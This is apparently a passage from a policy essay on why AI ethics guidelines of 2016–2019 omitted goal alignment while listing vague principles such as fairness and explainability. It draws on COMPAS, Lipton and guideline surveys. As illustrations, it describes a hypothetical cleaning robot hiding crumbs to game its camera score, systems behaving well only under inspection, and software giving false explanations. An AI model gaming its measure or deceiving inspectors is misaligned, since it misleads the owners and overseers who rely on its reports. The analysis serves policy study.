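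The IEEE's stated reason for the delay is the best explanation available. The IEEE may have wanted to avoid an argument, since weapons and AGI were also among the EU experts' most disputed subjects, but extended reality was hardly controversial, and the IEEE still listed Bourgon and Mallah as chairs of their committee. A difficult review could also have caused the delay, but there is no evidence of one.

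The 2019 edition has eight general principles, and one of them, "effectiveness", comes close to goal alignment. It requires the people who create and operate a system to provide evidence of its "fitness for purpose". The makers of a cleaning robot could not meet this principle with the camera score alone, unless they persuaded an inspector that the robot's purpose was to reduce visible dirt rather than to clean floors. "Fitness for purpose" was already familiar to engineers and covered much of what alignment researchers wanted, and it was included without any mention of superintelligence.

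### Cihon's case for joining

The recommendations in *Ethically Aligned Design* are the opinions of committee members and not IEEE's own position, as IEEE states in its summary of the second version. Separate working groups write the standards. By the end of 2017 the initiative had inspired a series of standards projects on subjects such as transparency, privacy, algorithmic bias and fail-safe design, but none was about whether a system has the right goals.

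Few people from the leading AI laboratories were in the groups that drafted AI standards. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for FHI's governance centre, described leading research organisations that worried about AI's risks as "conspicuously absent" from standards work. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft had joined the American committee that feeds into the main international one, and none had joined the British equivalent.

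Cihon's argument for taking part in standards work starts from the claim that the market does not reward safety research, a point that AI-risk organisations later made to the American standards agency. A standard for safety research would resemble a limit on pollution, which a company can save money by ignoring while other people suffer the harm. Cihon therefore thought that such a standard was unlikely to appear without a deliberate effort by the AI community, and that someone would have to enforce it.

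Enforcing a standard doesn't always require a new law. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country that regulates a product should use the relevant international standard if a suitable one exists. Governments can require the products they buy to meet a standard, and large companies can require the same of their suppliers. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, had spread to 171 countries by 2017, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per site. Cihon acknowledged that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems.

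Cihon noted that some people feared public engagement, such as testifying to legislators, might set back work on AI safety. Standards work carried less of this risk because a working group on neural networks attracts much less attention than a parliamentary hearing. Standards bodies also decide technical questions mainly on technical arguments, and Cihon thought a single researcher could have considerable influence in them.

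Cihon compared two places to start:

- **ISO and IEC.** These two international organisations had a joint AI committee, known as SC 42. Cihon expected it to have more influence, because governments already wrote ISO standards into regulations. Researchers had to join through a national body, at a cost of several hundred to several thousand dollars a year. A group within SC 42 was drafting reports on trustworthiness, bias and the robustness of neural networks, and Cihon thought the last was the best one to join.
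- **IEEE.** Most of its working groups were open to anyone who asked. Cihon recommended the ones on transparency and fail-safe design. The second was to produce procedures for "measuring, testing, and certifying" whether a system fails safely.

Members of the fail-safe project had to turn a vague property into a standard by deciding what counts as failing safely and how to test for it. Corrigibility needed the same work, and the IEEE had a process for doing it. The formal problems would have prevented a complete standard, but a group could have started with something narrower, such as how a system behaves when an operator interrupts it.

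### What Cihon thought was ready

One of the two prototypes Cihon offered was a way to measure how capable AI systems are, which could help governments judge risks and perhaps agree on limits. Cihon said this had to wait for more basic research.

The other, a safety checklist for researchers, could start at once. The AI-risk organisations had included it in their joint letter to the American standards agency in June 2019. Later standards could define levels of risk, set precautions for each level, and provide for outside certification. Cihon also suggested monitoring researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware.

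Cihon listed avoiding reward hacking among the practices that such standards might spread, and also pointed to the papers that the IEEE's committee on AGI had cited. Cihon thought the existing practices, though "tentative and incomplete", were better than ignoring safety, as long as nobody expected too much of them.

This contradicts the view that no one could write rules until researchers had finished the theory. But Cihon's report came out in April 2019, the same month as the final EU guidelines.

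In April 2020, Miles Brundage, Avin, Haydn Belfield and dozens of co-authors argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that principles were not enough, because outsiders could not tell whether developers were following them. They proposed independent audits, red-team exercises, rewards for finding safety problems, a shared record of AI incidents, and other mechanisms for checking developers' claims. An auditor could use these to check a claim about a system's goals as well as one about privacy, but the developer would first have to make a claim about goals, and a principle on goal alignment would have given developers a reason to make one.

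### How much was draftable

The table applies the main proposals to the cleaning robot.

| Proposal | What an outsider could have checked | What it would have done about the hidden crumbs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigible systems (2016) | Whether the system accepts shutdown and changes in the situations tested | Nothing, until the owner found them |
| Review boards with triggers set in advance (2016) | Whether the board met when a trigger occurred | Might have found them, if a suspiciously good score was a trigger |
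| Evidence of fitness for purpose (2019) | Whether the maker had evidence about the floor as well as the score | Would have found them, if the tester looked under the rug |
| A safety checklist (2019) | Whether the researchers completed it | Little, if they wrote down the camera score as the goal |
| Audits and shared incident reports (2020) | The auditor's findings and the incident record | Might have found them, and would have warned other makers |

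None of these is a test of what goals a trained system has, and on that point the research was not ready. But alignment researchers could still have offered usable material for the official lists, which did not need such a test. Drafters could have used the sentence on corrigibility as a principle and the review boards as a process rule. Both had been public since 2016, and the IEEE had published them under a licence that allowed other organisations to adapt them for non-commercial use.

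It is harder to say how drafters would have responded. The IEEE let alignment researchers write their own chapter, so skeptics did not have to agree to it. The EU experts would have had to accept a clause as part of a common text, and that agreement is much more difficult to get.

These cases were exceptions, and few people took part in them. Half a dozen committee members wrote the 2016 chapter, and more than two years later Cihon found little sign that the leading laboratories had followed them into standards work. People who had reason to know about the chapter also seem not to have used it. Avin had served on one of the IEEE committees, but he and Belfield did not ask for corrigibility in the advice they published for the EU experts in 2019. Tallinn and Rossi had served on another, and the guidelines they helped write do not mention corrigibility either.

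## Whether vague concepts could get in anyway: fairness and explainability compared

Vagueness cannot explain why drafters left out goal alignment, because they included other vague concepts. Most of the lists published by April 2019 include fairness and some form of transparency, although researchers had not agreed on how to define fairness or on what it meant to explain an AI system.

Drafters did not require an operational definition, one that tells an inspector what to measure, before they listed a principle. Fairness had several conflicting measures, while goal alignment had none. That difference matters a great deal for a law or a technical standard, but much less for a voluntary list. A more useful advantage of fairness and explainability was that officials could easily see how they applied to software already in use.

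### Why a risk score cannot be fair in every sense

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica's finding that it was biased against black defendants started a dispute about what "biased" means. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out the dispute. Among defendants who did not reoffend, ProPublica found that COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, found that black and white defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend.

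Both sides had their numbers right, as an example shows. Suppose a court uses the program to score 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 50% of group A and 40% of group B will reoffend. The program rates each person either high risk (a 60% chance of reoffending) or low risk (a 20% chance), and these percentages are accurate for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 750 | 500 |
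| Of those, how many reoffend | 450 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 250 | 500 |
| Of those, how many reoffend | 50 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

A rating means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But someone in group A who will never reoffend is almost twice as likely to be rated high risk as a similar person in group B, which was ProPublica's complaint. This happens because group A contains more people who will reoffend, so an accurate program has to rate more of that group high risk, and 40% of the people rated high risk will never reoffend.

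Chouldechova gave the general rule:

False-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates high risk. It equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m), where p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. The rate is 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%, for group A and 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.75, or 33%, for group B. If v is the same for both groups but p differs, the groups cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same m. In the real data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

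An engineer could try to give group A the same error rates as group B. The program would then give a high-risk rating to 375 of group A's reoffenders and about 167 of its non-reoffenders. That rating would mean a 69% chance of reoffending in group A and 60% in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same rating differently because of their group.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. It considered three conditions. Scores must be accurate within each group, reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-reoffenders. The example fails the third condition, because the average score of non-reoffenders is 44% in group A and 33% in group B. All three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend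 at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly. They can hold approximately only if one of those two cases is close to true. The proof also applies to a human judge who estimates risks.

Another definition, statistical parity, requires the program to rate the same share of each group high risk. The example fails this too, because the program rates 75% of one group high risk and 50% of the other. Chouldechova thought statistical parity suited hiring or university admissions, where the law may require it, but found it hard to justify for predicting crime.

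Fairness was in some ways less settled than goal alignment, because fairness researchers had several tests and a proof that most real products would fail at least one. Alignment researchers had no test for a trained system's goals.

### What it means to explain a model

Researchers often used the word "interpretability" for what officials called explainability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that the term "has no formal technical meaning", although many papers claimed that their models were interpretable.

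Suppose a bank says its credit-scoring model is explainable. The bank might mean that a clerk could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each input, such as the applicant's debts, has a plain meaning, or only that the software produces a reason for each refusal. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Lipton pointed out that people usually consider simple formulas easier to understand than neural networks, but that nobody can follow a formula with too many inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier.

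Reasons produced after a decision may also be false. If developers train a system to give explanations that people find satisfying, it may learn to give plausible ones that have little to do with how it decided. Lipton compared this to admissions decisions that people attributed to an applicant's "leadership" when the real cause was discrimination. New EU rules seemed to promise people a right to an explanation, but it was unclear how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct "and not merely appeasing". A bank's software could then satisfy customers with false explanations, much as the cleaning robot fools its camera.

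Interpretability was not much better defined by the time the EU guidelines came out. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton complained that researchers were still claiming interpretability without defining it, sometimes with only an appealing picture as proof. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), a survey from three months after the guidelines, still quoted Lipton's earlier point that the word covers more than one concept.

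Lipton also explained that people want interpretability when a model's formal objective does not match what matters in the real world. One example was a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and gave those with asthma a lower risk. The prediction was accurate because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively, and more of them had survived. But if a hospital had used the score to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of it.

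The pneumonia model did well on its training objective but would have done badly at the job the hospital needed it to do, so its fault is closely related to the cleaning robot's. Drafters who asked for explainability were asking for a way to notice such faults. They could also have named the fault itself, which is arguably easier to define than explainability.

### How often each principle appears

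In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 documents collected until 23 April 2019. These included the final EU guidelines, the House of Lords report, the White House report and the Asilomar Principles. They sorted the contents under eleven ethical principles, none of which appeared in every document.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | How clear the documents were about it |
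|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | They differed greatly over what to disclose, from source code to a system's limitations |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Meanings ranged from avoiding bias to sharing the benefits of AI |
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 | Mostly about discrimination, privacy and bodily harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | Few defined it |
| Privacy | 47 | Many left it undefined |
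| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Few defined it |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Some meant the freedom to flourish, others freedom from manipulation or surveillance |
| Trust | 28 | Some wanted to build it; one warned against too much of it |
| Sustainability | 14 | Meanings ranged from energy use to fairer societies |
| Dignity | 13 | None defined it, except to say that people have it and robots do not |
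| Solidarity | 6 | Mostly about AI's effect on jobs |

The figure for transparency overstates the support for explainability because Jobin and colleagues also counted disclosure and communication under that heading. A company can disclose what data it uses without being able to explain any decision its system makes. Even so, the table shows that drafters were generally willing to list a principle without defining it.

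Value alignment is not among the eleven principles. Jobin and colleagues mentioned "aligning AI with human values" once, as a strategy for doing good, and credited it to a Dubai government office and the second version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. They did not credit the Asilomar Principles, although these were in the survey and include a clause on value alignment. Their list of themes also has an entry for "Goals/Purposes/Intentions", but they placed it under assessing a system's impact, not under ethical principles.

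At least four documents raised the subject, not just two, because the Asilomar Principles and the American research plan of 2016 did too. That is not far below the six for solidarity. The survey's categories were based on established ethical theory, which had a name for solidarity but none for a machine having the right goals. The same gap had caused trouble when AI4People merged its six lists. The survey is therefore good evidence that value alignment was rare in the guidelines, but weaker evidence that drafters had considered it and found it too vague.

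Ryan and Stahl (2021), in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, sorted 91 guidelines under the same eleven headings in more detail. They have no entry for value alignment either, but several of its parts appear in different places:

- Under trust, organisations should ensure that their systems "function as intended". Ryan and Stahl traced this to guidelines from Microsoft, Sony and Deutsche Telekom, among others.
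- Under precaution, people should be able to interrupt a system or shut it down if it might do harm.
- Under harm, developers should assess and document a system's objectives and expected impact while they are building it.

"As intended" is as ambiguous here as in the EU guidelines, but companies were evidently willing to use such language in their own lists without waiting for a way to measure intentions. An alignment researcher could have shown drafters that these scattered demands belonged together.

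### What fairness had that alignment lacked

The COMPAS dispute gave advocates of fairness a documented harm to cite. ProPublica had records of thousands of defendants, and a reader could easily imagine being one of them. The case also helped explainability because, as Lipton noted, people who demand fair decisions often go on to demand explanations for them. Alignment researchers had real examples too, such as the pneumonia model and social media software that maximises clicks, but they usually told officials about hypothetical robots. Documented harm probably explains why fairness appears on lists so often, but it does not explain why dignity and solidarity were listed too.

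Drafters could also base fairness and explainability rules on anti-discrimination and data protection law, but no comparable body of law covered a machine's own goals.

Organised advocates also helped. At least five of the 84 documents came from groups or projects mainly concerned with discrimination or the inclusion of women, including a declaration by Amnesty International and Access Now. Another five came from data protection authorities. The AI-risk organisations and OpenAI contributed three: the Asilomar Principles, the report on malicious use and OpenAI's charter. This comparison is partly circular, because an organisation that publishes guidelines adds to the count of the principles it favours. But alignment researchers could have reduced their shortage of organised advocates more easily than their other disadvantages, since their campaign against autonomous weapons showed that they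 could organise.

Relevance to existing products seems to have mattered most. *Algorithmic Governance*, a blog post on the EU guidelines, lists credit scoring and hiring as areas where fairness had become a key notion. The EU experts did not need to forecast general AI to agree that a bank should not discriminate.

Goal alignment also applied to existing products, as the pneumonia model shows, but officials usually heard about it together with superintelligence. The lack of a familiar example from a bank or a hospital was a bigger obstacle than the lack of a definition.

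### Conflicting metrics are still metrics

A defender of the supply-side explanation can reply that the comparison is unfair because fairness had too many measures and goal alignment had none. Journalists with court records could calculate COMPAS's error rates without seeing how the program worked. A regulator could choose one measure, set a limit and check whether companies met it. The impossibility proofs even help, because legislators can learn from them which choice they have to make. Nobody could have set and checked such a limit for a trained system's goals, and researchers had also shown that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants.

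This is a good reply when it comes to binding rules. On the four questions about regulatory readiness, fairness does well on measurement and checks by outsiders, and mainly lacks an agreed definition and a pass mark. Goal alignment had a short definition but little in the way of measurement, outside checks or a pass mark.

The reply is much weaker for the voluntary lists, because it covers only fairness. Explainability had no agreed measure, and dignity did not even have a definition. The EU experts had also heard the objection about vagueness. In the European Commission's *European AI Alliance input for the first workshop of the AI HLEG*, one commenter told them that words like "trust" have an intuitive meaning but that "something more concrete is also needed", yet the experts still put "trustworthy" in the title of their guidelines.

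The experts' treatment of fairness shows how they could have dealt with goals. They left the hardest part, choosing between competing definitions, to developers. In their trial checklist of April 2019, quoted in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, they asked developers whether they had "an adequate working definition" of fairness, whether they had considered others, and whether they had metrics to test the one they chose.

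The same questions apply to the cleaning robot. What do its makers mean by a clean floor? Did they consider other meanings? How do they measure success, apart from the score they trained the robot on? Suppose that, going by the camera, the robot has removed 98% of the dirt, but an inspector who lifts the rug finds that it has removed only 60%. The 38-percentage-point gap is a crude measure of how far the score has departed from what the owner wanted, but fairness measures are also based only on a system's decisions, not on what goes on inside it.

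Such a test would miss a system that behaves well only during inspections, or one that can hide its mistakes from any inspector. The reply still holds for those cases, which worried alignment researchers most.

The EU experts could not have offered a test for goal alignment in advanced systems because the research was too immature. This may also have made them more hesitant to address alignment, since the Commission had asked for concrete guidance and they had fewer methods to recommend for it than for fairness. But it does not explain why they left out a principle on alignment, or a few questions about it for developers of ordinary products.

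Later work on the guidelines also suggests that definitions tend to come after principles. In *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), a review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena found that the same five principles were the most common, but that there was "sharp disagreement" over how to interpret and apply them. They advised policymakers to clarify the concepts so that they could become effective rules, and did not suggest withdrawing them in the meantime. Fairness still has no settled meaning. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter published nearly six years after the EU guidelines, describes fairness, justice and equality as "essentially contested concepts". If the EU experts had waited for an agreed definition, they would not have listed fairness either.
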